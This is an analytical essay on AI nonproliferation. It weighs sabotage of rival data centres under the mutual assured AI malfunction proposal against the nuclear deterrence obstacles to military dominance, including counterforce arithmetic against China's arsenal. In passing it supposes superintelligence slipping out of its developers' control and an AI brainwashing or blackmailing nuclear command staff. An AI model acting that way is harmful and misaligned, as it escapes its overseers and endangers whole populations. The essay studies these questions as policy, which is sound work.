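# Does enforcing AI nonproliferation take a smaller lead than military dominance?

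## Two goals: stopping a rival's AI project and defeating the rival

AI nonproliferation is the effort to keep the most dangerous AI away from states and groups that do not yet have it. The word comes from nuclear policy, where the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons lets five states keep nuclear weapons and commits its other members not to acquire them. AI has no such treaty. Governments restrict the export of advanced chips and companies guard their models, but a state that wanted to stop another from building a dangerous system would have to use persuasion, an agreement with inspections, or force.

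How well any of these would work may depend on how far ahead in AI the state is. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, made an early version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, would give whoever led in it a decisive military advantage, and that only American leadership offered a realistic path to a nonproliferation regime. Either claim could be true without the other. A state might be far enough ahead to stop a rival's project but not nearly far enough ahead to win a war against that rival.

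Suppose the United States leads in AI, and its intelligence agencies learn that China has begun training a system they think could take over most of the work of improving AI. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a leader in this position three options: race on to superintelligence and trust it with control, sabotage the states behind it, or make a deal with them. Sabotage is now a subject of policy debate. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, on how artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks) could shape US–China competition. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider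 Military Strikes*, Stokes wants the United States to consider striking Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching AGI. Critics widely called the idea reckless, according to the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a machine-written summary.

### What each goal demands

Enforcement means detecting a rival's AI project, judging it dangerous, stopping it, keeping it stopped, and withstanding the rival's response. It can rely on agreed inspection and penalties or on force.

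Marsh distinguishes the suspicion that a rival has undisclosed chips, perhaps in a secret data centre, from the suspicion that it is using known chips to train forbidden models. Satellite pictures can help detect a building, but they cannot show what the chips inside it are computing.

Judging whether the project is dangerous may be harder than finding it. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, see no obvious point at which a state would draw its red line. They are arguing against mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter bids for AI supremacy by threatening to sabotage them. In a comment under the article, someone writing as a co-author of the proposal suggests drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, in which AI does the work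 of improving AI. The commenter expects such an effort to last for months and to be visible from outside. That line would be usable if companies crossed it all at once, but they seem to be crossing it gradually. The AI company Anthropic wrote in 2026 that developers increasingly use AI to help train new models.

Physically stopping a project may be the easiest part of enforcement. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) opens with the Iranian drone attack that damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. Iran is far behind the leading countries in AI, but hitting a large fixed building takes weapons with enough range and accuracy, so at least this part of enforcement may not need a lead in AI. A site deep inside China, behind air defences, would be much harder to hit than one within reach of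 Iranian drones.

Damaging a rival's AI project does not necessarily stop it. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, a July 2026 model of strikes on data centres and chip factories, finds that the attacker's main difficulty is preventing the defender from installing new chips, more than destroying enough of the existing ones. Unless the first attack produced an agreement, the enforcing state would have to keep monitoring the rival and might have to keep attacking.

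The response comes next and could be anything from a diplomatic protest to nuclear war. According to the same model, a government would strike only if it had decided that the harm from retaliation was worth accepting. Under an agreement, all five tasks remain but can be done less aggressively. Inspectors replace spies, and fines or sanctions replace missiles. Yet *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that even an international regime of restraint probably needs credible deterrence, meaning that its members must believe others will detect violations and respond to them, in extreme cases with military force.

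Military dominance, by contrast, is the ability to defeat a rival, including its nuclear forces, with losses the winner would accept. The obstacle is the rival's second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that would survive an attack and could retaliate, such as missiles on submarines. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), superintelligence would have to meet two conditions to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. It would have to bring a very rapid leap in military capability, because rivals could keep pace with gradual improvement. It would also have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly.

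The second condition is demanding. In her summary of an interview on AI and nuclear deterrence, Luisa Rodriguez reports her guests' view that even a 95% effective first strike would not change the geopolitical stakes. Against a force of 300 warheads, such a strike would leave 15, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that the United States would risk even one major city to win a war with China. The attacker also cannot rehearse against the real target, so it would be risking its cities on an estimate of how well the strike would work.

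Some authors instead discuss a decisive strategic advantage, a position so strong that no rival or group of rivals could resist its holder. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. Such an advantage requires even more than dominance over a single rival.

A state that could disarm a rival could also stop its AI project, provided it could find the project. The reverse does not follow, since a state can destroy a data centre without being able to counter the rival's submarines. Whether stopping the project takes a smaller lead than defeating the rival therefore depends largely on how the rival would respond. If it would use nuclear weapons sooner than lose its project, the enforcing state would have to be able to destroy those weapons to withstand the response, so enforcement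 would require military dominance. If the rival would retaliate in kind or negotiate, enforcement could take a much smaller lead.

The two goals also differ in timing. Katzke and Futerman point out that an attack meant to prevent superintelligence has to come before the superintelligence exists. The enforcing state must therefore act with whatever lead it has by then, while a state seeking dominance can wait for its lead to grow.

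### Why compute is the usual point of control

Most enforcement proposals focus on compute, the chips and chip-time used to train and run AI systems. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. The other ingredients of AI are hard to contain because researchers change jobs and take their ideas with them, and a finished model is a set of files that, as Wildeford and Delaney note, a capable intelligence service could probably steal. Chips are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the best ones. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* estimates that the world has ten or fewer frontier chip factories and advanced packaging plants.

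Frontier training also concentrates those chips in places that are easy to spot. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 AI chips and hardware worth $7 billion. It needed 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households. The cost and power needs of leading systems had been doubling every year. Because data centres are large and run hot, Marsh thinks the United States could locate a high proportion of the world's compute without anyone's cooperation.

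In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that AI projects are visible and exposed to sabotage because they need many thousands of advanced chips. They add that this could change, because better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires, and developers may learn to spread one training run across many smaller sites.

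Chips differ in computing power, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the compute of one Nvidia H100 chip. The research group Epoch AI explains in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) that it divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. In January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, drawing over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

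H100-equivalents are a better measure for training models than for running them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the example of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. China probably bought about 1.5 million of them, which count as only some 224,000 H100-equivalents, yet the H20's large memory bandwidth arguably makes it better than an H100 at serving a finished model to users. Automated AI research consists largely of running models, so an enforcing state should consider that a rival with few H100-equivalents might be able to field more AI researchers than it would expect from that total. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced a separate index for running models that accounts for memory and the links between chips.

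### Three kinds of target

How large a lead enforcement requires may depend on whom the state is trying to stop. Terrorist and criminal groups cannot build anything like Colossus. Their likeliest route to dangerous AI is a model that someone else trained and then lost to theft or published for anyone to download, and Barnett and Scher expect developers to go on publishing highly capable models by default. Stopping such groups mostly requires leading states and companies to secure their own models and not publish them. These states already have military superiority over the groups, but it would not help much.

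A state without nuclear weapons can buy chips and build large sites, but it cannot answer an attack with nuclear weapons of its own. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that a halt must extend to every country, and that the United States and China acting together could bring other developers in or suppress their work. Suppression could still provoke retaliation. Iran attacked Amazon's data centres with drones in response to an American military operation, and some states without nuclear weapons have nuclear-armed allies.

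The disagreement is about nuclear powers, especially China. The points above about withstanding the response apply fully to them. Measures against weaker targets can also interfere with enforcement against nuclear powers. Barnett and Scher observe that a regime based on threats of sabotage needs AI projects secure enough to keep their models from non-state groups, yet open enough for rival governments to see each other's progress and disrupt it. Nobody has shown that one level of security can meet both needs.

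### Three measures of a lead

A lead in AI can be measured in months, compute, or military outcome. A lead in months is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present ability. A lead in compute is a ratio of chips. Military outcome is what one side's forces can do to the other's because of AI. Marsh uses months when describing a "Plan B" in which the United States builds a lead of at least a year and sabotages uncooperative projects.

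A country can have a large lead in compute but a lead of only months in model capability. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, yet Chinese models have trailed by months. Anthropic attributes this to gaps in export controls and to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, and argues that closing both routes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers and has an interest in the policy, but regardless of its motives, copying an advance takes less compute than discovering it.

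A lead of a given number of months is also a larger advantage when capability grows faster. If capability doubles every *d* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable. A six-month lead is therefore a factor of about 1.4 if capability doubles every year, and 64 if it doubles every month. These numbers are only illustrative, since there is no agreed scale of capability, but they show why the debate gives so much attention to automated AI research, which could shorten the doubling time. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Aschenbrenner, who had such an acceleration in mind, as writing that it is "plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive".

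Better models may not produce a better military outcome. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* quotes an analyst who expects a three-month gap between models to disappear quickly if the other side is faster at putting AI into operational use. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, which factories have to build. A state could have a one-year lead in models and seven times its rival's compute but be no better than its rival at finding submarines.

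Different readings of these facts lead to four positions. The first is that a small lead is enough, because dangerous AI projects depend on a few exposed sites and automated research could widen a narrow lead before a rival caught up. The second is that a state must dominate a nuclear-armed rival to stop its AI project, because the rival could otherwise answer any attack with a threat the attacker would not dare ignore. The third is that a verified deal between the United States and China, such as the one in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, can replace superiority. The fourth is that a state can protect itself against rivals' AI well enough, for instance with stronger cyber and biological defences, that it does not need to prevent them from building it.

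## The case that a small lead is enough

In the strongest version of the argument, a state only months ahead in AI might damage a rival's data centres and use the delay to make its lead permanent through automated AI research. The people who developed the parts of this argument did not combine them this way. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of years. The proponents of MAIM think sabotage works without a lead, and that no state should try to pull away from the others.

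### Aschenbrenner's two-year lead

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner hoped that the democracies would reach superintelligence with a "healthy lead" over China of perhaps two years. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer its adversaries a deal. If they accepted nonproliferation and safety rules, it would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in their affairs. He modeled the deal on the nuclear nonproliferation regime, which offered countries help with peaceful nuclear technology and ultimately relied on American military power.

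He did not think a two-month lead would be enough. A leader two months ahead would lose that lead if it paused for six months in the middle of automated AI research to check that its systems were safe. He also expected any treaty between close competitors to be unstable. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much from a secret crash programme. But in a close AI race, a state that cheated for a few months might win outright. He thought China would negotiate seriously only once it knew it could not win.

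Aschenbrenner thought a two-year lead would be enough to win a war. He wrote that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against nuclear forces, as the coalition's lead over Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead, and it lost 292 soldiers, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. By the time the United States could offer his deal, it would therefore have military dominance or be close to it, so his plan gives little support to the claim that enforcement takes a smaller lead than dominance.

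The nuclear precedent is also weaker than he suggests. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty together, and it let both keep their arsenals. American power helped keep nuclear weapons from other countries, but it had not stopped the Soviet Union from getting them, and the Soviet Union is the better comparison for China.

Aschenbrenner also warned in a footnote that states falling behind would have a strong incentive to disable the leader's computing clusters before the leader could turn superintelligence into missile defences or drone swarms. The leader would have to get through that period before it could benefit from a two-year lead.

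### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The danger in Aschenbrenner's footnote is the central idea of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) published the following March. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state cannot safely let a rival build superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it, which could kill everyone. Threatened states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would hesitate to start.

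In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the strategy, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that superintelligence differs from other military technology. Most disadvantages in weapons are harmful but tolerable. A state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers, however, could keep fielding new weapons faster than anyone else could respond, and some of those weapons might undermine nuclear deterrence. Promises of peaceful use would not reassure a rival such as Russia. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the danger to come from an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully automated AI research. Because a recursion could widen a lead of months very quickly, rivals would have to act while the leader was still only slightly ahead.

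Governments may not see AI this way. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI seriously endangers Chinese infrastructure, which is much less serious than a threat to national survival. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because its owner would have to convert it into wealth, power and influence, which might not always work. If Chinese leaders agree, they have less reason to risk a war over an American project, and the threat behind MAIM is weaker.

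The case also rests on AI sites being cheaper to damage than to build or protect. Hendrycks and Khoja consider frontier data centres too large and too hot to bury easily. They add that security at most AI companies is lax and that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money while its competitors spent theirs on better models.

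Iran's drone attacks on Amazon's data centres are some evidence that an attacker can do expensive damage cheaply. The Tony Blair Institute's *Iran's Attacks on Digital Infrastructure* (2026) values the facilities damaged in the first attacks at hundreds of millions of dollars and describes the cost to the attacker as small. Banking apps stopped working across the United Arab Emirates. In April another strike disrupted Amazon's operation in Bahrain for the second time in a month, according to AGSI, a research institute that studies the Gulf states. But Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran failed to achieve its aims and that commentators were wrong to declare the Gulf's AI ambitions over. The attacks therefore do not show that cheap strikes can end a national AI programme.

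Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses to a threatening project on a ladder. Espionage comes first, since a state has to know what its rival is doing. Above it are covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and, at the top, wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues for starting low because this gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a milder measure is enough. The ladder matters to the small-lead argument because a state can use the lower rungs against an opponent it could not defeat in war. Enforcement might therefore succeed before overall military strength became relevant.

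A threat of sabotage could also start the war it was meant to prevent, so the strategy includes ways to make the threat predictable. States would explain in advance how they would escalate, tie their threats to concrete security interests, and keep discussing where the limits lie. They would verify where chips are and let inspectors into data centres, using AI to help protect secrets and speed up the work. They would also avoid hardening their AI sites so heavily that rivals took it for a bid for dominance, since rivals could no longer stop a state whose sites were immune to attack. Partial protection could be dangerous too. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, states would have only missiles left to threaten each other with.

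Hendrycks and colleagues do not aim to preserve one country's lead. They reject a bid for an AI monopoly, and by "nonproliferation" they mean keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors such as terrorists. They propose deterrence between great powers. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the intended path as the United States and China slowly raising their AI capabilities together while each can still sabotage the other.

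### The reply to critics

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, questioned why a state would give up its project to avoid sabotage, since it would lose the project either way.

Suppose a state would gain *V* from superintelligence, sabotage would succeed with probability *p*, and successful sabotage would do the state further harm *C* beyond the loss of the project. If stopping counts as zero, racing is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pC*, so the threat of sabotage deters the state only if *p* is greater than *V*/(*V* + *C*). When *C* is zero, racing is worthwhile if sabotage has any chance of failing. When *C* equals *V*, a better than even chance of successful sabotage is enough to deter. The formula leaves out the risk of losing control of the AI, which favours stopping, and the fear that someone else will get there first, which favours racing.

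Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would race regardless of the consequences if it expected a strong response. Even if one did, they say, it would have to spend heavily on protection, might avoid the riskiest methods, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings. These effects would help the enforcing state by slowing its rival and justifying harsher measures later, but they wouldn't necessarily stop the project.

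David Abecassis objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that with enough transparency states could agree on earlier limits. The small-lead argument faces a problem on either timeline. Fast automated research could make a two-month lead overwhelming but would leave rivals very little time to interfere, while slower research would give them that time but reduce what the leader gains from being slightly ahead.

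Wildeford and Delaney object that AI progress offers no obvious red line. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work with a vague one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. The comparison is not very reassuring, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas two governments could sincerely disagree about whether a company had automated its research.

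Critics had also compared MAIM unfavourably with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM relies on preemption, so it needs neither a reliable second strike nor proof of who carried out the sabotage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* draws the same distinction. But preemption demands much better intelligence than retaliation, because a state has to recognise the danger beforehand instead of waiting for an unmistakable attack. A state practising MAIM may attack a harmless project if it acts too early, or face a superintelligence if it acts too late.

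Hendrycks and Khoja's example of preemption is the American effort against Iran's nuclear programme. The United States was far stronger than Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, so the case is weak evidence of what a slightly stronger state could do to China. But Hendrycks and Khoja only want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a more stable regime based on verification.

### Conditions for a threat that works

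MIRI tests the proposal against a checklist drawn from research on deterrence, including Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*. The rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the red line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The rival must believe that the deterring state is able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival's leaders must respond to incentives. MIRI agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that states will not passively allow others to build superintelligence, but it concludes that MAIM in its original form fails several of these conditions.

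Monitoring is the main problem. Fully automated AI research is a very late place to draw the line, because a rival could move quickly from ordinary automated programming to a weapon that disables nuclear forces. The line could be drawn earlier, at the abilities that make automation possible, but these are hard to separate from normal progress, since a model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance, when developers themselves cannot reliably predict what their next model will do and often make a model more capable after training it.

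Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because the threat depends on a red line that a state cannot monitor without inspections. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something else its rival values until the rival opens its data centres. But that would be ordinary coercion, in which a small AI lead might matter much less than economic and military power.

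MIRI is equally doubtful that interference would work. Developers watch a training run closely and can return to a saved version, so tampering may erase only the progress made since that save. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected about 11% of the machines it could have. AI chips of different makes, under different operators, would be hard to disable all at once, and an operator who noticed an attack could turn off the power. In the tabletop exercises described in the MIRI essay, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides continued, but more slowly. A few games are weak evidence, but the model in *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* supports the same conclusion.

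If sabotage only delays a project, a state may also have to threaten punishment. Deterrence theorists distinguish denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from punishment, which harms the actor even if the action succeeds. In the formula above, denial raises *p* and punishment raises *C*. A state that cannot bring *p* close to one has to rely on raising *C* by threatening attacks outside the AI sector, and a nuclear power might respond to such attacks in kind. The state then loses most of the advantage of having a narrow goal.

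MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could observe these activities more easily, and denying them would be more practical. But a government that complied would give up many uses of AI that threaten nobody, so it would agree only if it were offered more in return or feared a greater punishment.

### A veto for both sides

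If the optimists are right that sabotage is easy, a state that is behind can do it too. Delaney observes that the logic of MAIM fits any pair of rivals, though for simplicity he casts the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Stokes, quoted by Wilkins, considers the opposite case, in which China reaches AGI first. He says the United States, as the "laggard state", could sabotage the Chinese systems through infiltration or cyberattack, possibly without provoking large-scale retaliation. CNAS also recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology in that situation.

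Experts told Axios that data centres in the United States could also be vulnerable to physical strikes and cyberattacks, and that the Pentagon and other security agencies have little spare capacity to replace what they lost (*Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, 2026). *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) alleges that such sabotage is already part of Chinese policy. The article comes from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants the United States to go on the offensive, so the allegation needs support from other sources.

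One-sided enforcement works only if the leader can stop the follower's project and the follower cannot stop the leader's. Because data centres are fragile, the leader is more likely to be able to stop the follower, but the follower is also more likely to be able to stop the leader. Stronger evidence that sabotage is easy therefore weakens the case that a small lead lets one state impose limits on another while keeping its own programme. The result is closer to a mutual veto, in which neither state can safely build superintelligence alone because the other can prevent it.

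Hendrycks and Khoja would welcome this, because they think that states exposed to each other's sabotage will have a reason to accept inspections, and that the threat of sabotage can later back up an agreement. While it lasted, a mutual veto could keep superintelligence from everyone without anyone needing a lead, but the leading state would have to accept the limits it demanded of others.

More than two states might hold a veto. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Each additional state with the means to interfere could also mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance.

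### What a lead would add

A lead could still make one side's veto stronger than the other's. It might help most with intelligence, because the leader has already built something like what the follower is building. The leader knows roughly how much compute automated research needed and what the work looked like from outside, while the follower has to recognise a kind of system that nobody in its own country has made. A lead of only a few months might be enough to give this advantage. The advantage would shrink if the follower found a method that needed less compute, or stole a finished model and skipped the stages that the leader was watching for. AI-driven surveillance can also protect a project as well as expose one. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that closer monitoring will make covert sabotage harder.

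A lead may also bring better hacking. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) says that by March 2026 Anthropic had found nation-state-level hacking ability in its Mythos model. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI announced it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework, in one of its models. The two companies used different standards, but the short interval suggests that a state might have only months to exploit such an advantage before others had it too. Defenders can also use these models, and Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April to head off a cybersecurity crisis. Even an excellent hacker would face the problem MIRI raises, that a developer can restore its work and start again.

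Better protected sites would change the situation most, since a leader that could shield its own data centres while the follower's stayed exposed could enforce nonproliferation almost one-sidedly. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to deter conflict by making its AI sector more resilient, whereas MAIM would have states limit how far they harden their sites. A lead in compute would help with resilience. Chan testified to a US House committee in April 2026 that the four largest American data centre companies planned to spend $650 billion that year, while Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in three years. After equal losses, the United States would probably have more chips left.

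Protection depends much more on construction, air defences and spare equipment than on the quality of a country's models, and a lead of a few months would not provide these. Rivals would also see the work in progress, and by the reasoning behind MAIM, that would give them grounds to attack before the leader finished it.

A state with safe data centres and superior hackers would still have cities within range of its rival's nuclear missiles. Aschenbrenner expected two years of superintelligence to remove that danger. A state with a lead of a few months would have to rely on its rival backing down before the conflict became nuclear.

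## The case that stopping a nuclear power requires dominance

A state that attacks a nuclear power's AI sites risks retaliation, perhaps with nuclear weapons. The attacker has to accept this risk or remove it. To remove it, the attacker must be able to destroy the rival's nuclear forces or intercept whatever they launch, and a state that can do that with acceptable losses already has military dominance. If this reasoning is right, enforcement takes a smaller lead than dominance only against countries that cannot threaten nuclear retaliation.

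Suppose enforcement would prevent harm *B* but provoke a nuclear response with probability *q*, causing damage *D*. Leaving other costs aside, enforcement is worthwhile only if *qD* is less than *B*. A state could reduce *D* by disarming its rival, but that takes a very large lead. It might instead keep *q* low by acting in ways unlikely to provoke a nuclear response, or consider *B* large enough to attack anyway. The argument for dominance therefore works only if any attack big enough to stop the project would carry too high a risk of nuclear war.

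### Retaliation as a limit on any lead

Wildeford and Delaney argue that a rival can deter sabotage as it deters other attacks. They cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States warned that a destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. A missile strike on an American data centre would be riskier still, and Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney also describe how a state could raise *q* on purpose by committing in advance to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, while hardening its sites and hiding its progress so that rivals would not know when or where to strike. They have the United States in mind and call the strategy risky, but China could adopt it too.

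Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argue more broadly in an interview with 80,000 Hours that as long as a state has a secure second-strike capability, no lead in AI will let others dictate to it on the matters it cares about most, such as its territory or the survival of its government. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but this gives the United States little leverage over Russia on such matters.

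James Fearon, a political scientist, makes a similar case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He says conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome.

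A rival would bid more for an AI project if it expected superintelligence to decide who rules the world. The enforcing state would probably attack only if it believed something similar, so *q* is likely to be highest when *B* is also highest.

Fearon's reasoning also weakens the motive for enforcement. If secure nuclear forces protect China from an American superintelligence, they also protect the United States from a Chinese one, so Fearon sees little reason for preemptive attacks. The case for stopping a rival would then rest mostly on dangers that nuclear weapons do not deter. Fearon takes very seriously the danger that AI could help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons, but says he has no considered view on the danger that AI systems might act on goals of their own.

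None of this protects a country that has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally, though it may be unclear whether a country has such an ally. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) describes a defence agreement that Pakistan and Saudi Arabia signed in September 2025. Pakistan's defence minister later suggested that its nuclear capabilities would be available to Saudi Arabia, but he also reportedly said that nuclear weapons were "not on the radar" of the pact. A state considering an attack on a Saudi data centre would have to judge whether the pact included nuclear protection.

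### What it would take to disarm China

Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 Russia had 4,400 warheads in its military stockpile, the United States 3,700 and China 620. China's smaller stockpile makes it much easier to disarm than Russia, and China is also the closest rival to the United States in AI. Kristensen and Korda's estimates of China's forces are as follows.

| Chinese force | Launchers | Warheads | Attacker's main difficulty |
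|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles in silos | 343 | 221 | Scoring near-direct hits before launch |
| Mobile intercontinental missiles | 132 | 188 | Finding launchers that have dispersed |
| Mobile intermediate-range missiles | 300 | 100 | Telling nuclear launchers from conventional ones |
| Missiles on six submarines | 72 | 72 | Finding submarines at sea |
| Bombers | 20 | 20 | Striking before take-off |
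| Other stored warheads | – | 19 | Finding the storage sites |

Silos are relatively easy targets because they do not move. Press, in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, calculates that two American warheads had about a 79% chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and would have about a 96% chance today, because missiles have become more accurate. Greater accuracy also makes it practical to aim three warheads at one silo, which planners used to avoid because the earlier explosions could destroy the later warheads.

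If Chinese silos are equally hard, and the attacker does not know which of the 320 newest ones hold their estimated 150 warheads, firing two American warheads at each silo would use 640 and leave about six Chinese warheads intact. Firing three at each would use 960 and leave about one, if each warhead succeeds or fails independently. Those 960 are more than half of the 1,770 warheads the United States has deployed. The calculation also assumes that China does not launch before the American warheads arrive, but the Pentagon reports that Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes.

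Mobile missiles are harder to destroy because the attacker has to find them first. If the attempts were independent, an attacker with a 99% chance of finding and destroying each of the 132 intercontinental launchers would have only a 27% chance of destroying them all. At 99.9% each, there would still be a 12% chance that at least one survived. Real failures would probably be linked, since a decoy that fooled the attacker once could fool it many times.

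AI should help attackers find mobile launchers. Winter-Levy thinks that American satellites and aircraft probably collect more data than analysts can examine, and that models trained on pictures of the launchers, which China displays in parades, could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to bombard. But MacDonald, in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, finds that simple changes in how crews operate the launchers can easily protect them today, and that technical countermeasures could keep them safe into the near future. He argues that earlier studies assumed crews would operate them badly. Lalwani mentions some very cheap measures, such as netting over roads and decoy vehicles. Press is less confident in deception, because machine learning is good at finding faint patterns in noise. But the hider has the easier task, since only a few of its launchers need to survive.

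Submarines are even harder to find. Seawater blocks radar and most other signals, so navies rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Winter-Levy says that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. China's submarines carry 12 missiles each, probably with one warhead per missile, but that could still destroy 12 cities.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes a way around this. Radar satellites would look for the wakes of moving submarines, laser-equipped satellites would detect stationary ones down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones would follow the submarines that the satellites found. Winter-Levy doubts that drones have the endurance to follow them. He also expects China to use decoys that play recordings of submarines, and to protect the real ones with sensors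 in its own waters. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States tracked Soviet submarines well, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic, but it still could not have carried out a disarming strike.

An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate from getting through. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to do this and the hardest to assess. Fearon expects states to isolate their command networks more strictly. He also points out that disabling a network would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system. Some states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system called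 Perimeter to retaliate if the leadership appeared to be dead.

Missile defences would have to stop whatever survived. Winter-Levy mentions that Americans have discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might block North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. A rival can add decoys more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors, and it can avoid the defences with nuclear torpedoes or smuggled bombs.

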